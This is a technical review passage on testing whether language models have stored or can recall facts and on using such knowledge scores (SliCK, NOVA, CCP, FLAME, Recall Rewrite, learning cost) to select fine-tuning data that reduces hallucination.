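The researchers wrote ten questions, four of them multiple-choice, about each of 2,150 facts. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In the storage test, the model continued a passage that broke off just before Paterson's name. In a second version, the same passage ended with a question about the bassist. To test recall, the researchers left out the passage and asked which bassist formed the band and which band Paterson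 formed, phrasing each question two ways.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a language model graded the answers. A question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count. The two definitions are then:

- The model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage.
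- The model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

The difference between "at least one" and "all" is deliberate. One success shows that the fact is somewhere in the model, but a model that really knows a fact should be able to produce it however someone asks. Calderon and colleagues also repeated the recall questions with "thinking", which let the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answered. The table gives the percentage of facts for five of the 13 models they tested, and the last column adds two of the categories in their results.

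| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking | Encoded but not known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 32.5 |

In the largest models, then, nearly every failure on these facts is a failure of recall. The Gemma models matter more for choosing training data because they are closer in size to the students in most selection experiments. Gemma 3 27B had stored about three-quarters of the facts but could recall fewer than half of those. With reasoning, GPT-5 recalled roughly two-thirds of the facts it had stored but couldn't recall directly, while Gemma 3 27B recalled only about a fifth of its own.

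Obscure facts are harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. If a real Tarsenyi had a short Wikipedia page, a large model would probably have stored her birthplace but might well fail to recall it.

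Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74.0% when the question ran backwards, from the answer to the subject. When the models only had to pick the answer from four options, backward questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could recognize links that they couldn't produce, which is why a high P(True) score doesn't guarantee that a student can state the fact unaided.

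Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between their two phrasings, but this may not contradict the results from SliCK and from Jang and colleagues' capitals. Calderon and colleagues' phrasings were both ordinary questions, a much smaller change than turning a sentence into a list entry. Their test also compared success rates over all the facts, which would be the same if one phrasing helped with some facts and the other helped equally with others.

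One weakness of the storage test is that a passage of about a hundred words may let a model guess the fact. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts they judged hard to guess, and discarded any fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to one of its questions. About 2,200 of the 5,000 candidates passed the automatic checks. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favor in pre-training, so models have probably stored a smaller share of the facts in other kinds of text.

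### Where to draw the boundary

These tests draw the line between known and unknown facts in different places. If a student gets a fact right on 10% of attempts, whatever the wording, SliCK classifies it as weakly known, while Calderon and colleagues' definition classifies it as unknown. Becker and colleagues, who removed unknown claims from training answers, used a rule that falls between these two, though it would almost certainly classify this fact as unknown too. They asked five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.

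A fact that the student gets right on 70% of attempts is harder to classify. If every wrong answer contradicts the claim, the claim has about a 48% chance of passing Becker and colleagues' test, so one run might keep it and the next might delete it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats knowledge as yes-or-no when models may know things partially. Partly known facts did well in training, so these borderline claims are probably the most important ones for a filter to keep.

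Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use the model's confidence instead to decide which questions fall within its knowledge boundary. They measure the entropy of the model's response, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few words. Questions with low entropy count as known and those with high entropy as unknown. This method needs no reference answer, but it would count a confident mistake as known, because that also has low entropy. Training data already comes with reference answers, so there is little reason to select it without checking the model's responses against them.

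Wang and Lu also mention that earlier work distinguished prompt-agnostic knowledge, which doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, from prompt-sensitive knowledge, which does. These correspond fairly well to HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown, respectively.

### What should "unknown" mean when choosing data?

Suppose student B fills in "Szeged" when completing an encyclopedia article about Tarsenyi, but can't name the town when asked where she was born. Whether a selector should keep her birthplace in the training answer depends on why training on unknown facts does harm.

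If the harm comes from a learned habit of guessing, recall matters more than storage. Student B can't recall the right town, so training it to name one teaches it to guess, even if the fact is stored somewhere in its parameters. The birthplace then counts as unknown. Storage matters more if the harm comes from new facts interfering with old ones, because a fact that is already stored may need only a small change to the parameters. Training on it might even make it easier to recall.

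The WeaklyKnown facts offer some indirect evidence. After Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on Unknown facts for 50 epochs, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions had fallen by about 40 points from the best stopping point. With WeaklyKnown facts, it had fallen by about 21 points. So training on facts the model could barely recall reduced accuracy roughly half as much as training on facts it never recalled. However, some of the WeaklyKnown facts were probably lucky guesses, and some of the Unknown ones were probably stored in the model.

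Kaplan and colleagues also tested facts that were not in the training data. Leaving Unknown facts out of the training data prevented most of the 21-point loss on held-out MaybeKnown facts. But accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts collapsed only when the Unknown facts were left out, and stayed at about 14% when they were included. A strict filter would therefore protect a student's recall of facts it sometimes gets right but weaken its recall of those it rarely does. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on firmly stored facts may tune the model to a kind of retrieval that doesn't work for weakly stored ones.

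None of these studies compared training a student on facts it had stored but couldn't recall with training it on facts it had never stored, so it is still unsettled whether the first kind should count as unknown. The experiment looks feasible. A researcher could sort facts for one base model with Calderon and colleagues' two tests, build training sets matched for topic and popularity, and measure how much each set damages what the model could already do. The two sets should do about equal harm if guessing is the main problem, but the stored facts should do less if the main problem is interference.

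For now, it seems sensible to test the student under the conditions in which it must produce the fact. Most target answers state facts without reasoning first, so a fact that the student can recall only with thinking should count as unknown for those answers. If the target answers include reasoning before each fact, the test can allow it too. Backward questions, such as asking for Tarsenyi's name given Szeged, seem unnecessary, since a biography of her only requires the student to recall Szeged from her name. By that standard, Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowing is stricter than a selector needs.

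## How is knownness scored in long answers, and does selecting by it work?

SliCK starts from a question with one short answer, unlike most instruction data. Becker and colleagues counted an average of 18.5 claims per answer in the English part of Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced set of instructions and answers. About 62% of those claims required knowledge the student would have to supply itself. A developer can score such an answer as a whole or claim by claim, or skip scoring and train the student on its own answers.

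### One score for the whole answer

NOVA, the method behind the familiarity results of Si and colleagues, gives each instruction-answer pair a single score. It works like this:

1. Sample ten answers to the instruction from the base model at a temperature of 0.7, with a few worked examples in the prompt.
2. Measure how much the ten answers differ. The model's internal state at the last token of each answer serves as a summary of that answer, and F_ins measures the spread of the ten summaries.
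3. Group the ten answers by meaning. A small natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. Find the group that best matches the target answer. F_res is the number of answers in that group divided by ten.
5. Divide F_res by F_ins to get the familiarity score.

A student scores well only if its answers are both consistent and correct. If it always dates Tarsenyi's death to 1926, its answers agree with each other but not with the target, so F_res is low.

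F_res is coarse, because with ten samples it can only take values in steps of 0.1. Requiring implication in both directions is also strict for a long answer. Student A knows all four claims about Tarsenyi, but a true biography that leaves out Szeged or adds her teacher's name is not equivalent to the target. A long answer full of familiar facts could therefore score as low as one full of unfamiliar facts.

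Si and colleagues' published examples from Alpaca fit this. The pair with the highest familiarity is a request for the opposite of "assured", with the answer "Doubtful." The pair with the lowest is a request for five songs for a summer party. When they add a quality score, the bottom pair is a question about how to impress a customer, with the answer to listen carefully, keep commitments and try to exceed expectations. A student probably has all of that knowledge already, but it could give the advice in many ways.

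### Entropy from ten samples

Si and colleagues define F_ins as the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the ten summaries. If Σ is their covariance matrix, d the number of dimensions and λᵢ the eigenvalues of Σ (the variance along each of its main directions), the entropy is

½ log det Σ + (d/2)(log 2π + 1) = ½ Σᵢ log λᵢ + G

where G is a constant. For Llama 3 8B, each summary is a list of 4,096 numbers. Ten points can vary in at most nine independent directions, just as two points in a plane always lie on a line. So at least 4,087 of the eigenvalues are zero, their logarithms are minus infinity, and the entropy is minus infinity for every instruction.

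The formula in the preprint avoids this because it has no logarithm. It gives F_ins as ½ Σᵢ λᵢ + G, and Si and colleagues use the same formula in the published conference version. It isn't equal to the formula with the logarithm, but it is easy to compute because the eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the ten summaries. It also fits the accompanying text, where F_ins approaches G when the answers agree. With the logarithm, F_ins would fall without limit in that case. Either the logarithm was left out by mistake, or NOVA uses total variance, which Si and colleagues call entropy.

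*INSIDE* (2024), an earlier hallucination-detection method that Si and colleagues cite, keeps the logarithm and adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix so that no eigenvalue is zero. A recent implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026) sets the constant to 0.001. Adding the constant works for ranking a model's answers by uncertainty, but it wouldn't fix NOVA. In 4,096 dimensions, the 4,087 empty directions would contribute about −14,100 to F_ins, while G is only about 5,800, so F_ins would be negative. Dividing F_res by it would then rank the best matches last.

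The printed version has a milder problem, which is that F_ins is nearly the same for every instruction if the total variance is small compared with G. F_res then determines almost all of the ranking, and F_ins mostly breaks ties. Si and colleagues don't report the variances. F_ins did help, however they computed it. On the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, the biography score was 50.5 with the full method, 47.6 without F_ins, 48.4 when they measured agreement by perplexity instead, and 47.9 when they used overlapping words. The results can be valid even if the printed formula is wrong, but anyone who wants to reproduce them has to decide which formula to use.

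### What NOVA gained

For the biography test, a language model splits each biography into claims and checks them against a reliable source. FActScore is the percentage of claims the source supports. Llama 3 8B scored 42.4 after training on all the original Alpaca pairs, 48.1 after training on the top 5% by IFD, and 50.3 after training on the top 5% by NOVA. Each model answered every prompt, so refusals did not affect the scores.

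Most of the gain was possible without measuring familiarity. IFD achieved 5.7 of the 7.9 points, and two other selection methods that ignore what the student knows scored 47.9 and 48.2. The comparison includes no randomly chosen 5% subset, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training on less data. Both NOVA and IFD scored lower as the subsets grew, falling to 45.9 and 42.2 respectively at 15% of the data.

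Biographies from the NOVA model were also shorter, averaging 17.9 claims versus 21.0 for IFD. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly nine supported and nine unsupported claims per biography for NOVA, and ten and eleven for IFD. NOVA therefore avoided about two unsupported claims for each supported one it lost. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but it is a smaller improvement than the scores alone suggest.

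Selecting by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies in the earlier results, but it badly weakened instruction following. Si and colleagues therefore added back a quality score, using a small reward model trained on 3,751 pairs that language experts had revised, and averaged its ranking with the familiarity ranking. The "Doubtful." example suggests why this was necessary, since a student trained mostly on closed questions sees few full answers.

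### The probability of each claim

A score for a whole answer can't separate the two unknown facts in Tarsenyi's biography from the rest. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, score each claim instead. GPT-4o first splits the answer into claims. For each token in a claim, they take the student's most probable alternatives and have an NLI model compare each with the original token in context. An alternative may imply the original text, contradict it or do neither. The score for the token is then

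c = P(alternatives that imply the original) / P(alternatives that imply or contradict it)

Suppose student B gives "Szeged" a probability of 0.002 and other towns a total of 0.3. Then c is 0.002 / 0.302, or about 0.007. At the word "botanist", it might give 0.3 to "botanist", 0.2 to "plant scientist" (treated here as one token), 0.1 to "chemist" and 0.2 to "Hungarian". "Hungarian" neither implies nor contradicts that she was a botanist, so it doesn't count, and c is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Unlike perplexity, this score penalizes "botanist" only for words that would change the fact, not for every other word that could have come next.

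A claim's claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, is the product of c over all its tokens. Wu and colleagues subtract this product from 1, so in their paper a high CCP means the student is uncertain. Becker and colleagues describe the score the other way round, with a low CCP marking an unknown claim. They call the method of cutting such claims UNIT-cut.

Wu and colleagues remove the most uncertain quarter of all the claims in the dataset, and GPT-4o rewrites the answers without them. Because the cut is a fixed share, a student that knew every fact would still lose a quarter of the claims, and one that knew half would keep many it didn't know. Multiplying c across tokens also gives long claims lower scores, since ten tokens with a c of 0.97 each give a product of only 0.74.

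The student's prediction of each token also depends on the earlier part of the answer. If a biography has already mentioned the University of Szeged, "Szeged" becomes an easy guess for the birthplace. In such cases, CCP is closer to Calderon and colleagues' storage test, in which a passage leads up to the fact, than to a test of recall.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well CCP separates true from false claims in trained students' answers. Even with the best threshold, the average of its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims was about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a claim is true isn't the same as whether the student knows it, but the figure suggests that CCP is a noisy signal.

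The cuts nevertheless had a clear effect. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on growing shares of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers with many obscure details. When the model was trained on 10% of the set, 56.5% of the claims in its biographies were true, compared with 50.2% when it was trained on all of it. Once they had cut the uncertain claims, more data made the model more truthful. It also became less helpful according to GPT-4o, which was told to ignore correctness. Both changes were statistically significant across their settings.

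Because of that loss, Wu and colleagues' preferred method, UNIT, keeps every claim and adds a section at the end of each training answer listing the claims the student is uncertain about. This training did not significantly change how truthful or helpful the main part of the student's answers was. But on biographies, the trained student's own lists of doubtful claims separated false claims from true ones only slightly better than chance, at 51 to 55%.

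### Answers written by the student

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, avoid scoring claims by assuming that a student knows what it writes. In their first experiment, the base Llama 2 7B wrote two sets of biographies of 500 people, one using retrieved documents and one from memory. The retrieval set was far more factual, with a FActScore of 55.4 compared with 39.1. They then trained a student on each set and tested both students on 183 other people. The student trained on the retrieval set was less factual, scoring 35.7 compared with 37.9.

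That gap is small, but it was much wider after preference training, in which a model learns to favor one of two answers. A student trained to favor the retrieval-based biographies over its own fell to 23.5, while one trained to favor the more factual of its own biographies reached 41.6. An absolute rater would have chosen the retrieval-based biographies both times.

FLAME applies this to general instruction data in two steps. A model first classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. If it doesn't, as in a request for a story about a pig on the moon, FLAME keeps the human answer. If it does, FLAME replaces the human answer with ten written by the base model, which is prompted with the five most similar instructions and their human answers.

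Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 Open Assistant instructions. The biography score rose from 44.7 to 49.5. Supported claims per biography fell slightly, from 21.1 to 19.9, while errors fell from 26.8 to 19.5. The FLAME student followed instructions no worse than the student trained on human answers, winning 51.2% of comparisons between them. The score rose by 2.8 points on a second set of factual instructions and fell by 0.2 on a third.

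However, the assumption that a student knows what it writes is weak. If student B is asked for a biography of Tarsenyi, it may guess, wrongly, that she was born in Debrecen. FLAME would then train it on that false guess, and since Lin and colleagues use all ten samples, the training answers might name several different towns.

Becker and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called Evidence Rewrite. The base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. GPT-4o mini checks the claims in the longer version against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones. This removes Debrecen, but a lucky guess of Szeged would survive, because the method treats any true claim the student produces as known.

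### Questions about each claim

Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the original answer and tests the student, a base model, on it. GPT-5 mini lists the answer's claims, including unstated ones that the answer relies on, such as that a haiku has three lines. It sets aside claims that rest only on the prompt, opinion or general reasoning, and writes five questions about each of the others. The student answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.

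Under the rule described earlier, the claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The rule requires two supporting answers because one question might give the answer away, and it allows two contradicting answers because a vague question may have more than one correct answer.

One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten replies from Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. No reply to any question about the claim supported it, so it counted as unknown. GPT-5 mini then removed the sentence, although it was true, and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

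The rule can go wrong, as it did with the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Seven replies supported the claim, and they must have come from at least four different questions, though the rule requires only two. The other three replies named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin and came from three different questions. The rule allows at most two, so the claim counted as unknown.

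Yet nine of the ten replies gave the right year, which was all this claim added, since the answer had already named Warsaw as the capital. If two of the wrong cities had come from the same question, the claim would have passed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with four replies supporting it and none contradicting it.

For Qwen 3 4B, Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 claims, or 20.6% of those that needed knowledge. About 5% of the removed claims had at least six supporting replies out of ten, like the Warsaw claim. Another 19% had no contradicting replies. In one such case, the student described language models correctly, but GPT-5 mini did not count this as support for a claim about *large* language models. So a fair number of the removals probably had more to do with the questions or the judging than with gaps in the student's knowledge.

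The edits were usually light, with the median answer keeping 97% of its length. If GPT-5 mini found too little left to answer the question, it replaced the whole answer with a sentence declining to answer for lack of information. It did this in 302 of 3,467 cases, not always sensibly. In seven of those cases, it had removed no claims. In one of the seven, the user had eaten no food that day and asked whether this meant they had eaten no pizza.

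### The methods compared on one student

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the Open Assistant data with the same settings, then asked each student for biographies of 500 people. The table's counts of false claims are approximate, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Training answers | FActScore | Claims with support | Supported claims | False claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
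| Original | 34.1 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 43.1 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 6,100 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

FLAME did not help here, although it did for Lin and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the student is smaller. A 4-billion-parameter model gets more facts wrong than a 70-billion-parameter one, so its own answers contain more false claims to train on. Lin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student also gained nothing from training on its own biographies, scoring 37.9 compared with 39.1 for the base model. The replication also seems to have used one sampled answer per instruction instead of ten.

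Recall Rewrite has by far the highest FActScore, but this version of the metric counts a refusal as fully supported, so a student that refused every request would score 100. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points. Becker and colleagues say the score reflects a more cautious student rather than better answers to the same questions.

A fairer comparison uses the 248 people whom both the original student and the Recall Rewrite student wrote about. The original student averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while the Recall Rewrite student averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims therefore rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller improvement than the jump from 34.1 to 76.4.

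By this count, UNIT-cut avoided almost a third of the false claims and lost only 18 of 5,061 supported ones, with no increase in refusals. Recall Rewrite avoided many more false claims (about 7,000) but lost 2,500 supported ones. A developer whose users would rather have no answer than a wrong one might still choose Recall Rewrite, but UNIT-cut gave the better result for someone who wants full answers, even though its measure of knowledge is noisier.

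Becker and colleagues also tested the students on 500 subjects of other kinds, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share of supported claims was 76.6% with the original answers, 81.2% with UNIT-cut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. These gains were smaller than on biographies, probably because the original student was already right more often. In total, the UNIT-cut student made slightly more supported claims than the original student, while the Recall Rewrite student made 1,902 fewer.

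Recall Rewrite helped OLMo 3 7B as well as Qwen. The share of supported claims in OLMo's biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and its refusals rose from 3 to 120. Becker and colleagues filtered the data separately for each student, but did not train either one on the answers filtered for the other. That swap would show how much of the benefit comes from matching the answers to the particular student, and how much from removing facts that most small models lack.

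### Good refusals and bad ones

The Recall Rewrite student's refusals on biographies were mostly sensible. It declined to describe 252 people, 248 of whom the original student wrote about. In 224 of those 248 biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, the original student described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. At least 70% of the claims were true in only one biography, that of the Brazilian president Lula.

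On the other subjects, the Recall Rewrite student refused 55 times, and in 8 of those cases the original student's answer was mostly right. In one of them, about the blood clot drug Lovenox, all 21 claims in the original student's answer were supported. The Recall Rewrite student was also better at declining questions about invented concepts, refusing 66.3% of them compared with 43.9% for the original student, although more of its refusals were on questions that had an answer.

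The student learned much of this from the 302 refusals in its training data. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same rule for removing claims but limited the training refusals to 100. The student then refused only 66 biographies, and its FActScore was 49.7. Of its claims, 43.9% were supported, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%, and it produced 2,989 supported claims against UNIT-cut's 5,043. So removing unknown claims helps, but most of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies depends on replacing whole answers with refusals.

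### From all known to all unknown

Comparing methods can't isolate the effect of unknown claims, because the methods also change length, wording and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which knowledge-dependent claims they kept in the answers. The table gives the results on biographies.

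| Known claims in training | FActScore | Claims with support | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.9 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 38.4 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

FActScore falls as the share of known claims drops from 100% to 50%, but replacing the remaining known claims with unknown ones makes almost no further difference. If every unknown claim did equal harm, the middle row would have a FActScore of about 54. The share of supported claims follows the same pattern, as do results on other subjects, where FActScore was 86.1, 80.4 and 79.5.

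The experiment has one flaw: the answers also became shorter, averaging 16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims. This seems unlikely to explain the pattern, since the scores didn't change between the last two rows even though the length did.

Refusals probably explain much of it. All three students saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the first learned to refuse often. In its training data, a lack of knowledge always led to a refusal. The other two sets also contained many answers that went beyond what the student knew, so their refusals were not a consistent guide to when to decline. Kang and colleagues found something similar on TriviaQA, where a student learned when to decline only if "I don't know" appeared on the right questions.

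Ordinary data falls in the untested part of the range. By Becker and colleagues' rule, Qwen 3 4B already knew 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims in Open Assistant. The goal of filtering would be to raise that figure towards 100%, but the three training sets don't show whether an imperfect filter that reached, say, 90% would get half of the benefit or almost none.

They also tested looser rules. When they ignored contradicting replies, the filter kept 84.7% of the knowledge-dependent claims instead of 79.4%, so the standard rule would have removed about 6% of the claims it kept. With 100 training refusals in both cases, FActScore on biographies fell from 49.7 to 42.9. Most of the drop came from refusals, which fell from 66 to 38, while the share of supported claims barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.2%. Requiring one supporting question instead of two had much the same effect, with 34 refusals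 and 43.0% of claims supported. The refusal counts are small, so some of the difference could be chance. If the pattern holds, a filter that lets through a few unknown claims will make the student refuse less often well before it makes the student's answers less accurate.

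## Which scores pick better training data when they are compared?

Most direct comparisons of selection methods measure a student's general ability after training, such as how well it solves problems or follows instructions. They test whether scores that depend on the student find more useful data than ratings do, but they can't show which score best prevents the student from inventing facts.

### Choosing a teacher

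Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They used 20 models as teachers, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, and five small base models as students. All the teachers except GPT-4 answered the same 100,000 instructions, and each student trained on one teacher's answers at a time. They scored each student by its average on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a GPT model compares the student's answers with a GPT-4 model's.

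Larger teachers often gave worse results than smaller ones from the same family. Qwen2-7B was a better teacher than Qwen2-72B for all five students. Llama 3.1 70B beat the 405B version for four of the five, but never by more than 0.8 points. When the researchers trained one student on four random samples of the same data, its scores ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. A teacher's strength still mattered somewhat, since Qwen2.5-72B was the best or second-best teacher for every student.

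Two students, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, learned best from answers written by their own instruction-tuned versions. Zhang and colleagues found that such answers did badly with GRAPE's coding and mathematics data. One student here also did badly with them. Qwen2 1.5B got its second-lowest score of 19 from its own tuned version, probably because that model wrote poor answers.

To predict the best teacher without training on every dataset, Xu and colleagues proposed a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

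CAR = r / (1 + β · L)

Here r is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and L is the student's average loss on them. β sets how much the loss counts, and they used β = 3. If one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, their CAR is 4.0. If another teacher's answers have a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.7, their CAR is only 3.5, because the higher loss outweighs the higher reward. The formula works only for positive rewards, because with a negative reward a higher loss would raise the score.

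The paper ranked the teachers by each score and compared each ranking with the students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.889 for CAR and 0.871 for the best reward model alone. About 70% of that small gain came from one student, Qwen2.5 3B. With a weaker reward model, CAR averaged 0.798 and the reward alone 0.804, although the paper describes CAR as better there too. The absolute rating therefore accounted for nearly all of CAR's correlation with the results.

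The student's perplexity correlated positively (0.432) with training results, so teachers whose answers were less predictable to the student tended to be better. In this data, low loss alone does not indicate a better teacher. At most, it helps distinguish between teachers whose answers are about equally good.

### Learning cost

Hu and colleagues removed differences in correctness before comparing scores. For each mathematics question, 30 teachers wrote solutions, and a language model discarded any with a wrong result or a substantive error in reasoning. Its verdict matched the majority of four human judges on 192 of 200 solutions. An average of about 25 correct solutions remained for each question from the MATH set, and each selection method chose among them.

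Their own method chooses solutions with a low learning cost, which is an estimate of how large an update a solution would cause in the student. For one weight matrix W, the squared size of the gradient is a sum over all pairs of tokens:

‖∇W‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ)(gᵢ · gⱼ)

The vector zᵢ is the student's representation of token i as it enters the matrix, and gᵢ is the error signal at that token. When two tokens have similar representations, their contributions to the update add up if their errors are similar and cancel if their errors are opposite. The researchers drop pairs in which both tokens belong to the question, because the contribution of these pairs hardly changes from one solution to another.

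Computing the error signals for 30 solutions to every question would be slow. Hu and colleagues replace them with quantities from a single run of the student over each solution:

S = (1 − λ) · d_A² · ‖μ_A‖² + λ · d_A · d_Q · (μ_A · μ_Q)

The average loss per token is d_A for the answer and d_Q for the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are averages of the student's final-layer states over the answer and the question, after scaling each state to length 1. The weight λ balances the two terms. A solution gets a low score if the student predicts its tokens well and the student's internal states vary in direction.

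For each question, the method sorts the solutions by score, divides them into five groups and draws one at random from the lowest-scoring group. Training runs for three rounds, and the method scores all the solutions again with the updated student between rounds. Scoring the 30 solutions to each of 1,000 questions took 80 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter student.

The six tasks were four sets of mathematics problems and two tests of general instructions, IFEval and LiveBench. The researchers used six students and give full results for five, with these averages over the six tasks:

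| Student | Learning cost | Next-best method | Perplexity | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.19 | 21.00 | 12.07 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.43 | 49.12 | 28.41 | 31.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.26 | 56.78 | 31.49 | 31.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.48 | 29.30 | 19.91 | 23.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.34 | 47.62 | 30.28 | 39.74 |

Learning cost beat the next-best method by a modest 3.2 to 4.2 points for every student. The next-best method was usually GRACE, which picks the teacher that best matches the student and uses that teacher's solutions throughout. Some of this lead may come from variety, because drawing a new solution each round can show the student three different solutions to one question.

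The score also strongly favors teachers from the student's own model family. In a test with nine teachers, three of them Qwen models, the best-scoring solution for a Qwen student came from a Qwen teacher about 99% of the time. Hu and colleagues report that drawing from the best-scoring group instead reduces this share to about 34%. Under their published rule, however, the best-scoring of five groups would contain only one of the nine solutions, so both procedures should have given the same result.

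### Why did perplexity do so badly?

The gap of nearly 29 points between learning cost and perplexity for Qwen2.5 7B needs explaining because the two scores are closely related. The loss d_A is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, and it is the main reason one solution to a given question has a lower learning cost than another.

The most likely explanation is that the perplexity row shows the results of choosing high-perplexity solutions. Hu and colleagues tested choosing both high- and low-perplexity solutions, but they report only one row for perplexity. They also measured how well each method's ranking matched the ranking by true gradient size. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.844 for learning cost and −0.838 for perplexity, so reversing the perplexity ranking would give 0.838, almost the same as learning cost.

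A version of the method that keeps only the losses and leaves out the internal states gives a better comparison with GRAPE's rule than the 29-point gap, which was not measured under equal conditions. For any one question, this version ranks solutions exactly as low perplexity does. On MATH, it did worse than the full score for both students tested, so the internal states add something.

Hu and colleagues' tables also give no scores for the students before training, though all six had already been through instruction tuning. A low score afterward could therefore mean that the data taught the student little or that it damaged what the student could already do. Likewise, learning cost may have improved the students or only harmed them less than the other selection scores did.

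Other results in the paper suggest that the weak baselines' selections harmed the model. Qwen2.5 7B solved 18.0% of the MATH problems after training on the solutions selected by perplexity. After training on solutions from the single strongest of nine teachers, Qwen2.5 0.5B solved 20.1% and the 3B model solved 54.6%. An instruction-tuned 7B model is unlikely to have started out weaker than a model with a fourteenth of its parameters, so the selected solutions probably damaged its problem-solving method or the format of its answers.

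About 95% of the gap between learning cost and perplexity comes from the four mathematics tasks. On the general tests, perplexity trailed learning cost by 6.3 points on IFEval and 1.8 on LiveBench. For these tests, one model wrote all ten candidate answers to each instruction, and nobody filtered them for correctness. GPT-5 rated 998 of 1,000 sampled answers as high quality, so a quality rating would barely have distinguished the candidates.

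### A score that changes with the student

A student-relative score usually assumes that the same degree of difficulty suits every student. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring the Curriculum*, drop this assumption. Their data-model compatibility score has three ingredients:

- **Quality, Q,** is a reward model's score for the answer, which stays fixed.
- **Difficulty, D,** is the logarithm of the student's IFD, in the version that divides perplexities.
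- **Capability, C,** is the student's average log probability per token on 100 high-quality answers held out from training, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The score blends a formula for weak students with one for strong students:

Score = (1 − f) · M_low + f · M_high, where f = C² / (C² + (1 − C)²)

M_low = 5√Q + 2.1 · D (with the second term only if Q is above 1.1)

M_high = 5Q · exp(−0.1 · (D − 0.056))

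A student with a capability of 0.2 gets 94% of its score from M_low, which rewards difficulty. At 0.8 the weights are reversed, and M_high mildly penalizes difficulty. Huang and colleagues say that strong students do best with moderately difficult data, but M_high as printed always falls as difficulty rises.

C is closer to a measure of fit than of ability. On the MATH data, Qwen2.5 3B gets a higher C than Qwen2.5 7B (0.41 versus 0.38), although the untrained 7B model solved 35.8% of the problems and the untrained 3B model solved 10.2%.

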